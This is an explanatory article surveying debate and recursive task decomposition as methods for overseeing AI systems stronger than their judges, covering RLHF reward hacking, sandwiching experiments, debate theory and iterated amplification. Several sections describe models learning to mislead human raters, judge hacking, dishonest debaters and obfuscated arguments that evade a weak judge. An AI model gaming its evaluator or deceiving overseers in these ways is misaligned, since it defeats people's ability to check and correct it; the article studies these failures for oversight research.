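# Debate and Task Decomposition for Overseeing Stronger AI: The Proposals, the Implementations and the Evidence

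## What problem do debate and decomposition try to solve?

Debate and recursive task decomposition are two methods that AI researchers proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In debate, two models argue about an answer and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides who wins. Decomposition splits a hard question into smaller ones until each is easy enough to check. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which means giving accurate feedback on work that the supervisor cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets the standard that supervision should stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance.

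### Training on feedback

Some tasks have a clear measure of success. A Go program can play against itself and learn from who won, even if top human players might not recognise its best moves as good. Most of what people want from AI has no such measure. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) calls these "fuzzy tasks". Its main example is health advice, which someone has to judge because there is no formula for grading it.

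The standard way to use such grades is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters look at pairs of outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. A variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the raters with an AI judge, which is cheaper and covers more tasks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect developers to use the previous generation of model to grade the next one, so the judge would routinely be weaker than the model it grades.

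*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time thinks it is correct, and the reward model's imitation of that rater. Training acts only on the third. Wherever it departs from correctness, the main model can raise its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Judge hacking is reward hacking that exploits systematic errors in the judge, such as overrating long or confident answers. Neither requires an intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

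Suppose a model writes a forty-page report on whether a city should replace its water mains. A table on page 23 confuses failures per mile with failures per kilometre, and the right figure would reverse the recommendation. An official with an hour to grade the report reads the summary, checks three references, finds them sound and gives the report top marks. A duller report with the right figure and more hedging scores lower. If this happens over thousands of reports, the training favours polish. Some real reports contain much cruder errors, such as made-up web addresses, which are easy to catch. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 paper, found that commercial models and research agents made up 3 to 13% of the web addresses they cited.

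Researchers dispute how far ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. Wen and colleagues trained models on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, then gave human evaluators three minutes per reading question and ten per program. After training, evaluators approved the programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were hardly more often correct. They also accepted wrong answers to the reading questions about 24 points more often. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training runs had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered. The reward model was never given the story. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model in the one setting they re-ran, accuracy rose to 72%, compared with about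 50% in the original, and the reward hacking disappeared.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute the size of the reported effect, and their objection looks well founded. The original experiment still fairly illustrates an extreme form of the oversight problem, where the grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and the model mostly cannot determine the right answer. But it is a poor guide to how often normal training leads to that situation.

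Raters have trouble even with easier material. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between two texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halves the reward signal but barely changes the reward model's score on the standard accuracy check, so a developer relying on that check would miss the problem.

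### The hope that a part is easier to check than the whole

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that when a task is too complicated for a person to judge directly, an equally capable opponent should attack the answer. In the water-mains example, a second model would point to the table on page 23, and the official would need to check only one conversion, which takes a minute. Decomposition also gives the official small checks, by asking a separate question about each table. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, compared a debate, which eventually narrows to a claim that is easy to verify, to a person dividing a difficult task into manageable pieces. Iterated amplification, the best-known decomposition scheme, trains a model to imitate a person who has help with these smaller pieces.

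Both proposals therefore assume that checking a well-chosen part is easier than checking the whole, which may not be true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018), a companion proposal, explicitly assumes that evaluating outcomes is easier than producing behaviour. Debate and decomposition also require that the evaluation can be broken into pieces that a weak judge can handle one at a time.

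Checking a report piece by piece can miss some errors. Every sentence may be true even if the report leaves out the one study that contradicts it. Other errors arise when the pieces are combined. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through AI systems in which an orchestrator coordinates several agents researching a question. In one such system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the orchestrator, so a supervisor who checked only the agents' notes would have missed most of them. Someone also has to know which part to check, and that may take as much skill as writing the report. In the slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), Bowman left open whether, for some answers, even the simplest argument is too hard for any judge to follow.

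### A different thing with the same name

Much of the literature uses "debate" to mean something else. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own, usually with three copies and two rounds. The copies nearly always ended up agreeing. On short arithmetic problems, the procedure raised accuracy from 67% to about 82%.

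This multi-agent debate is a way for models to improve their own answers. It has no weaker judge, and no copy gains anything by exposing another's mistake. Copies that share a misconception can settle on it together, and Du and colleagues found that the copies tended to agree with each other. In debate for oversight, the two sides cannot both win, and success depends on whether a judge less able than either side can tell which is right. Improved answers in multi-agent debate are therefore not evidence that debate works for oversight.

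### Sandwiching

Supervising a system that outperforms every human is hard to practise, because nobody could check the result. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between non-experts, who are less capable than the model at a task, and experts, who are more capable. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any expert help, including existing expert writing. Once they are satisfied, the experts check the work. The non-experts stand in for humanity facing a stronger system, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

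Bowman and colleagues ran a first trial in 2022, in which participants used a chat assistant without any special technique. They answered either exam questions from many specialist subjects or questions about a long story that they had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
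| Non-experts with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The trial relaxed the design by using answer keys instead of experts and by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no real overseer would. The team dropped the best performer from each group of five, reasonably, because someone who beats the model unaided cannot represent a less capable overseer. Even so, the participants were overconfident. On exam questions where their pooled vote was at the scale's maximum confidence, they were right 81% of the time.

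A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that the problem would be so easy to solve, arguing that business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know the business have been trying to write good contracts together for centuries, yet an owner who also knew the law would still usually do better. On the further worry about models that surpass all experts, Cotra guessed that methods that work across many subjects and many levels of human skill should keep working slightly beyond the highest human level. That seems plausible, but it is much less reassuring about models far beyond that level.

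### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

Most debate experiments are simplified versions of sandwiching, with an answer key in place of the experts and often a small AI model as the non-expert judge. The experimenter then has to decide what makes the judge weaker than the debaters.

An information gap exists when debaters see material hidden from the judge. Typically this is an article, and software confirms that the debaters' quotes from it are genuine. A capability gap exists when everyone sees the same material but the debaters know more or reason better. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) adds a tool gap, in which only the debaters have a calculator.

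Showing the judge the article closes an information gap, and a genuine quotation from it closes part of the gap. A capability gap has no comparable fix, because a judge can read every line of a proof and still not know whether one line follows from the last. Hiding the article also makes debate look more effective, because a judge who has read nothing is close to guessing and almost any text will help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) objected to relying on hidden text because the gap between people and superhuman systems is likely to include reasoning and creativity as well as facts.

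Capability gaps are also harder to establish. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, measures them by asking what the judge believes before the debate starts, since there is no gap if the judge already knows the answer.

### What to compare debate with

The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge gets the question and no adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced another baseline, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions. Kenton and colleagues (2024) treat this as a worst case of human feedback, where raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to the everyday situation of someone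 deciding whether to believe a chatbot.

The choice of comparison can determine the result. In a hypothetical example with 100 two-choice questions, a judge accepts an adviser's answer nine times in ten when it is correct and rejects it three times in ten when it is incorrect.

| Condition | What the judge hears | Judge right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | nothing | 70 |
| Consultancy | the right answer defended 50 times, the wrong one 50 times | 45 + 15 = 60 |
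| Debate | both answers defended every time | 68 |
| Open consultancy | the right answer defended 90 times, the wrong one 10 times | 81 + 3 = 84 |

The judge answers eight more questions correctly with debate than with consultancy here, but would have done better still by ignoring the debaters. Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, and the judge then hears only the case for that answer. Some later work no longer assigns the consultant an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026), the consultant defends an answer that the stronger model actually gave.

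The open-consultancy figure is misleading in the other direction. It is the best in the table, yet the judge waved through seven of the adviser's ten wrong answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues push this to its limit with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes everything. It would score 90 here while providing no oversight whatever. They propose measuring how much better it pays the adviser to argue for the truth:

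ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

The agent score difference (ASD) is the log of the judge's confidence in the true answer when the adviser defends it, minus the log of the judge's confidence in the false answer when the adviser defends that instead. Using the invented acceptance rates as these confidences, consultancy gets log 0.9 − log 0.7, or about 0.25. The adviser therefore scores slightly higher for defending the true answer, even though the judge does worse than with no adviser. That incentive is arguably what matters for training, though the measure depends on today's models being able to imitate a dishonest adviser convincingly.

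### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

That table reports only judge accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdict is right. Answer accuracy is how often the trained model's own answers are right, and the two can differ. If a model gets half its problems wrong and the judge judges every answer correctly, answer accuracy is 50% and judge accuracy is 100%. If the model is right 95% of the time and the judge approves everything, both figures are 95%, even though the judge has caught no mistakes. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 paper therefore scores the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, a statistic that accounts for both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections and gives no credit for approving everything.

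Judge accuracy is popular because it is easy to measure. Researchers prompt existing models to argue and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. Measuring answer accuracy requires training a model against the judge, and a judge who does well with untrained debaters may do badly with ones that have had thousands of rounds to find its weaknesses. Researchers can watch for this on mathematics problems, where they know the correct answers. They have no such answers for open-ended research or summaries of very long documents, so they could not see answer accuracy start to fall and stop the training in time.

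## How was debate meant to work?

For questions with no answer key, Irving and colleagues proposed taking the reward from a game between two copies of a model. Someone asks a question. The two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning the winner gains what the loser loses, so the debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating.

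The debaters learn by self-play, as Go programs do, so every improvement gives the model a stronger opponent. People are too slow to judge every practice debate, so developers could train a reward model to predict human verdicts, as in RLHF.

Two rules distinguish this game from a school debate or a trial. First, nobody assigns the debaters a side, and both may give the same answer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expected ties to be common between strong players, since anyone who disagreed with a true statement would lose. Second, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made ten. Judges may find this odd, and someone who hears one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one. But this rule allows a short debate to substitute for a very long one.

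### Narrowing the dispute

Suppose a council wants to know how much it spent on repairing water mains last year, and the answer is spread over 4,096 invoices. Alice says £9.2 million and Bob says £8.7 million. The judge has time to look up only one invoice. Bob disputes Alice's total, so Alice has to split it into £4.4 million for the first 2,048 invoices and £4.8 million for the rest. The judge checks that the two figures add up. Bob accepts the first and disputes the second, so Alice splits that into £2.3 million and £2.5 million, and Bob disputes the £2.5 million. Each split halves the number of invoices in dispute. After twelve splits, they disagree about a single invoice, which Alice puts at £540,000. The judge looks it up and finds that it is for £40,000, so Bob wins.

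Bob could have exposed the extra half-million even if Alice had hidden it elsewhere or spread it over hundreds of invoices. Her subtotals must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too. Bob can dispute a wrong subtotal at each stage until he reaches a single invoice. If her total had been right, he would have had to dispute a correct figure at every stage, and finally the amount printed on an invoice. The judge does twelve small sums and looks up one invoice. Bob has to do far more, because he must add up the invoices himself to tell which half is wrong.

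Most questions can't be answered by simple addition. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can check whether Bob is right about the two weeks, but a verdict for Bali also depends on Alice having no better objection. A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and that path is evidence about the others only if Alice is skilled enough that she would have taken a better one if it existed. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that focusing on one disputed consideration works perfectly when considerations combine by something like addition, but may not work in general.

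### Why a liar should lose

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. As an argument, it runs:

1. Both debaters play optimally, or close to it.
2. When a debater defends a false answer, an honest opponent can find a flaw in the defence and steer the debate to it before the statements run out.
3. The judge gets the last small question right.
4. From 2 and 3, an honest debater beats one who defends a false answer.
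5. From 1 and 4, debaters who play to win give true answers.

If this is right, the debaters will not settle on a popular wrong answer either, because if Alice gives one, Bob does better by contradicting her than by agreeing.

The case for premise 2 is that a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the honest side needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this with a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel, which was guaranteed to be genuine. Alice might truthfully say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob has to invent another detail that fits everything around it. In informal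 play the honest side usually won. But the organisers usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, because people find it hard to make up consistent detail quickly, a weakness that a model might not share.

Premise 2 is still the most doubtful of the three. It fails against an obfuscated argument, which has so many steps that neither debater can feasibly find the flaw. Even in the very simple debates that Kovařík and Carey modelled in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Self-play largely solves the problem of ability, since both debaters are the same model. Truthfulness is better seen as the argument's conclusion than as a further assumption, but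 the argument doesn't support that conclusion if one of its premises is false.

Some questions are too hard for either debater to answer. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater can defend the admission against an opponent who says the question is answerable. Otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice a debater failing to admit ignorance if its opponent couldn't win by pointing that out.

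### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues supported the proposal with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They modeled the judge as a computer limited to polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The problems such a judge can solve alone make up the class P.

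A single adviser can help the judge by providing a written solution to check. For example, the judge might need to decide whether any setting of 100 true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰, far too many to try. An adviser who knows one that works can write it down, and the judge can check it almost at once. Problems whose "yes" answers a judge can check like this make up the class NP. As far as anyone knows, the adviser has no comparably short way to show that no setting works.

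A written solution is also inadequate when the question is about a contest. Suppose Alice says that the first player can force a win in a board game lasting 40 moves, with ten legal moves at each turn. To prove it on paper, she would need a reply to each of the 10²⁰ sequences of 20 moves that the second player might make. In a debate, she can play the game against Bob instead. Bob picks the strongest replies, so if she beats those, she would have beaten the rest. The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who won.

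| Help for the judge | Form of the claim the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work out the answer | P |
| One adviser | There is a solution that passes the check | NP |
| Two optimal opponents | There is a move such that, whatever the reply, there is a move such that… | PSPACE |

The power comes from taking turns. Each of Alice's turns stands for a "there is" and each of Bob's for a "whatever the reply", while a single adviser can supply only one "there is". *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes the general version, in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge reads them and names the winner. Deciding whether the first player can force a win is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

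The method used on the invoices also works on a computation. Suppose Alice states the result of a program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion. She writes down what the computer's memory contained at the halfway point, and Bob says which half has the error. After 40 halvings one step is left, and the judge checks it. This works for any program whose memory is small enough to write down, however long it runs. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read very little of a debate. For a calculation with about a million logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to locate the step that Bob disputes and three to check it.

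Most researchers believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved in late November. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue. Theorists had long considered this analogue a warm-up for the real problem, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

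A more practical difficulty is that the theorem describes what perfect players could do. An honest Alice may have to run half a trillion steps to learn what the memory held at the halfway point. Irving and colleagues therefore assumed debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who is limited but never makes a mistake. Neither assumption holds for trained models and human judges. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, add that assuming unlimited computing power leaves open whether the liar gains an advantage once that power is limited, and they designed later protocols to reduce the honest side's work. The original theorem is best read as removing one objection, by showing that a judge can in principle reach correct verdicts on problems far too hard for the judge to solve.

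Debate can need a second debater when the task depends on a black box, such as people's opinions about whether a contract clause is clear. For tasks with an exact mathematical definition, a 1992 theorem showed that a single prover with unlimited computing power, questioned by a judge who may toss coins, can also establish anything in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that this theorem fails for black-box tasks, while the version with two opponents still works. Chen and colleagues have since shown that a single prover is enough in some of these cases, for instance when a small share of wrong human answers would not change the result.

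### Handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues ran their one formal experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. They trained it on pixels drawn at random from the non-black parts of the images, then left it unchanged. It identified the digit correctly 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six.

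In the debates, both players saw the full image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announced their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and won that image if any of them succeeded. In a version that was harder for the honest player, the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

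| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The figures for debate are the share of pictures on which the honest player won. The liar was much harder to catch when it could change its story during the game. With four pixels, debate added less than 12 points in that case, compared with 37 when the liar had to commit to one story.

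The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge was easily convinced that a 5 was an 8, probably because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules did not allow it.

The players were not trained to debate. Before each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge's scores, so the experiment came close to optimal play by brute force and did not test whether training could reach it. The judge was a fixed classifier, without a human's prior opinions or lapses of attention. The debaters had more information than the judge but were no more capable. They could reveal only genuine pixels, while debaters using language can make false statements. The honest player did well because a picture of a 5 tends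 to contain more pixels that suggest a 5 than pixels that suggest another digit. The MNIST experiment cannot show whether arguments in ordinary language favour the truth in the same way.

### The authors' own doubts

Many of the problems that Irving and colleagues raised concern the judge. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to correct it, particularly if his rebuttal relies on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not. They suggested panels of judges, better selection and training, but did not know whether any of these would be enough. They were also unsure whether people can follow the debates. A dispute might be about one line in a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. A judge who knows basic logic may be able to see that the line follows from the previous three without understanding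 the terms in it, but it is unclear whether people can do this reliably against a debater looking for a step that only appears to follow.

Random processes create a different problem. If Alice says that a fair coin came up heads twenty times in a row, each toss is plausible, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a million. Checking one toss at a time will never expose her. The paper left open how to design a natural debate about random processes, which most forecasts involve.

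"AI Safety via Debate" also offered no guarantee that training would work. Self-play might go in circles, with both debaters learning to be honest, then forgetting how to spot lies because they never meet any, until one starts lying again and wins for a while. Real debaters would also play only approximately well, and the argument for honesty under perfect play does not automatically extend to them. The paper acknowledged that training a powerful model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Its defence, which depends on premise 2, was that the opponent is rewarded for exposing any deception.

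### The case for testing people

Irving and Askell argued that doubts about human judges call for experiments on humans, and that researchers could run these without waiting for better AI by having people play the debaters too. Language models can now argue fluently, so human debaters are no longer essential, but doubts about human judges still call for experiments on humans.

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out will reach better verdicts with debaters than without, but a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make them very good at that. Debate would then help when the judge's ability is above some threshold and do harm when it is below. They called this an intuition and said it might fail because the threshold could vary so much between questions that even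 strong judges fall below it on many of them.

A fair test of debate is hard to design. The experimenters must know the right answer without the judge knowing it, and the wrong answer must be believable. The full proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or the honest side could write it out. The judge also needs something to check, which rules out questions like the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Most importantly, the debaters must be good at lying. People who know a subject well have mostly practised telling the truth about it, so honesty could easily appear to win only because the dishonest debaters lacked skill. Irving and Askell worried more about experiments making debate look better than it is than about experiments making it look worse.

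In one of their informal trials, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was the honest debater. The honest debater could not tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In the next trial, about how fast quantum computers can solve the formula problem described above, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and the others who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell stressed that two debates are not data, but the first suggests that it matters whether the judge can ask questions, since the honest debater lost despite being right and knowing why.

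### The defining features

The original proposal has five features against which to compare later experiments:

1. Training brings the debaters to near-optimal play. The argument for honesty says little about models that have merely received an instruction to argue.
2. The debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Irving and colleagues assigned one side to lie only for the purposes of experiments.
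3. The debate recurses: each reply narrows the disagreement, until what is left is a claim small enough for the judge to check.
4. The final verdict comes from human judgement, either directly or through a model trained to imitate it.
5. The questions are open-ended, and include questions about values and others for which nobody has an answer key.

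## How was recursive decomposition meant to work?

Decomposition relies on a person, rather than a debate opponent, to find the part of an answer that needs checking. The person splits the question and gets an answer to each part from a copy of the model in training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such scheme, iterated amplification, for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system. One person can neither do these tasks nor judge the results.

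### The training loop

Each round of iterated amplification has five steps:

1. A person receives a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers. The person reads the answer and asks another sub-question, up to a fixed number.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that answer directly, without any sub-questions.
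5. The next round starts, with the improved model as the helper.

Christiano and colleagues use Amplifyᴴ(X) to mean a person H working with copies of the model X. The model learns to imitate Amplifyᴴ(X), which improves as the model does because H then has better helpers.

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and bus lanes. The person splits the question in two, then splits each half in two again (the figures are invented):

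| Level | Question | Tram | Bus lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What would it cost over 30 years? | £580m | £320m |
| 2 | What would it cost to build? | £400m | £80m |
| 2 | What would it cost to maintain? | £180m | £240m |
| 1 | How many trips a day would people make on it? | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | How many trips a day do people make on the route now? | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | What share of those trips would switch to it? | 40% | 25% |

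At first the model answers at random, so its help is useless. The person can still answer the easiest questions alone, such as by looking up what a similar tram line cost to build, and the model learns to copy those answers. In a later round, the person asks the model for the building and maintenance costs and adds them up, and the model learns to give the totals in one step. Later still, the person asks only for the total costs and the number of trips. The tram costs £260 million more and carries 15,000 more trips a day, or about £1.60 per extra trip over 30 years. The person decides this is worth paying, and the model learns to recommend the tram.

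That decision is a value judgement, and no outside measure can confirm it. Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn such judgements from how people combine answers, while also learning to estimate costs.

People are too slow to do all this splitting and combining, so a second model learns to imitate the person's part and generates most of the training data. It has to keep learning because the helper's answers change as the helper improves. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that adds a safeguard, in which the person and the model's copies also inspect the model at intervals during training.

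If everything goes well, the finished model approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person. Questions are split only to produce training data, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way from the team. This makes it much faster than the team, but nobody can then check its answers by reading the sub-questions.

The scheme depends on a person with several copies of the model doing better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small, since the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. They also expect copies to be easier to organise than people, because copies can work one after another and have no office politics. This is a reasonable argument that one round can help. But further rounds will keep helping only if the model gains more from the teamwork than it loses through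 imperfect imitation, and if there is always another way to split questions that improves the answers.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five computational puzzles, with a hand-written program standing in for the person. The program had a built-in method for splitting each puzzle. When it needed a basic fact, such as whether two points in a network were connected, it received the correct answer directly rather than from the model.

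| Task | Question | How the program split it | Times the program was consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle, repeated up to 63 times? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that other variables define? | Ask for the two values in its definition | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
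| Shortest path | How far is one point in a network from another? | Ask for the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | Fill one blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, for example, the program might need to find where card 7 ends up after 40 shuffles. It queries the model for the card's position after 20 shuffles and gets "position 31". It then queries the model for where a card in position 31 ends up after another 20. By this stage the model has learned to answer questions about 20 shuffles, so the program only has to put the first answer into the second question.

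Finding a short path broke down less neatly, because none of the questions the program asked was smaller than the original. To find the first step, the program asked the model the same question again, got a second suggestion that was either the model's or a random neighbouring point, and kept whichever appeared closer. This worked because comparing two suggestions was slightly better than accepting one, the kind of small improvement that Christiano and colleagues thought would be enough.

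They compared the amplified model with one that learned from the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown, but needed about twice as much computation per question. The comparison model required tens of millions of correct answers, while the amplified model needed only the thousands of consultations shown in the table. This would save a great deal of work if an expert had to supply the examples.

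The model learned from its own earlier answers and never saw the correct answers to the full questions, so training could easily have failed. The results show that such training can be stable. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiments did not test whether people can split real problems, because a program did all the splitting, on puzzles with known solutions. The researchers trained the model to imitate answers, whereas important applications would probably train it to maximise a learned reward. They also chose sets of questions that already included every sub-question the model would need. For a real task, developers would have to work out what those sub-questions were.

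### HCH, the idealised version

If the loop ran forever and the model imitated perfectly, it would approach a process Christiano named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post he first published in 2016, defines it using the example of Hugh, who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

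A version with a fixed number of levels is easier to picture:

HCH₀(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q with no help

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCHₙ

HCH₂ is Hugh with assistants who have assistants of their own. Christiano considered the unlimited version the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what someone would conclude with unlimited time and help. A commenter on the post objected that more than one process might fit the definition, and that some could be weird. For instance, if Hugh always passes the question on unchanged and repeats the answer he gets, any answer is consistent with the definition. Limiting the number of levels solves this, since the Hughs at the bottom have nobody to ask.

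Nobody can build HCH, so any real system would have to approximate it with a trained model, whose capability would be limited by the training method. Christiano did not know whether this model would be as capable as one trained by the same method without having to approximate HCH. He guessed that it probably would be if it was trained on rewards, but probably not if it was trained by imitation, which means only predicting what a person would say. The 2018 experiments used imitation.

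### The factored cognition hypothesis

HCH can give wise answers only if its members can think well together while each sees very little of the problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is that workers who each lack the whole context can together do hard thinking in small steps. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied the idea, describes it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks.

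In an early design, each worker received one question and perhaps 15 minutes. The worker could make notes, ask sub-questions and reply. A different person answered each sub-question. A question about a long book came with a link to the book, so the worker could open a few pages or pass the link on. Such a system can in principle run any computer program, since each worker can carry out one step. If it fails at a problem, that is probably because no worker can work out in 15 minutes which steps are needed.

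Some kinds of thinking seem especially hard to split up. A student who solves a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook relies on weeks of earlier exercises, which a worker who has just arrived hasn't done. Christiano imagined a more extreme case, in which people who have never learned calculus each work for a single day and must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. None of them has time to understand the subject, so the understanding would have to be spread across the group, yet the group would still have to write individual sentences that were correct. Christiano thought this sounded hard. Decomposition would need to achieve something similar to supervise a system that understands things no person does.

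Workers without context may also fail to notice what they are contributing to. Someone who multiplies two tables of numbers cannot tell whether the result will help design a vaccine or a poison. Early critics of amplification argued that a system built from well-meaning parts may therefore not be well-meaning as a whole.

Rare mistakes are a problem too. Suppose each question splits into ten, and this happens at four levels. The tree then contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 questions. If each worker makes a mistake one time in a thousand, and any mistake ruins the final answer, the chance that the final answer is right is 0.999¹¹¹¹¹, or about one in 67,000. If three workers answer every question and the majority answer is used, the chance rises to about 97%.

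The voting works only if the workers make their mistakes independently. *Universality and security amplification*, another of Christiano's posts, considers a clever argument that persuades a worker to sabotage the project. If ten copies of that worker read the argument, it would persuade them all. Copies of a single model are particularly likely to share mistakes, so the 97% is optimistic. But many real mistakes would not affect the final answer. In the toy experiments, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next, though the program used there never split a question badly.

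### Recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification splits up the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* introduced recursive reward modelling, in which people split up the evaluation instead and the model can do the task by any method.

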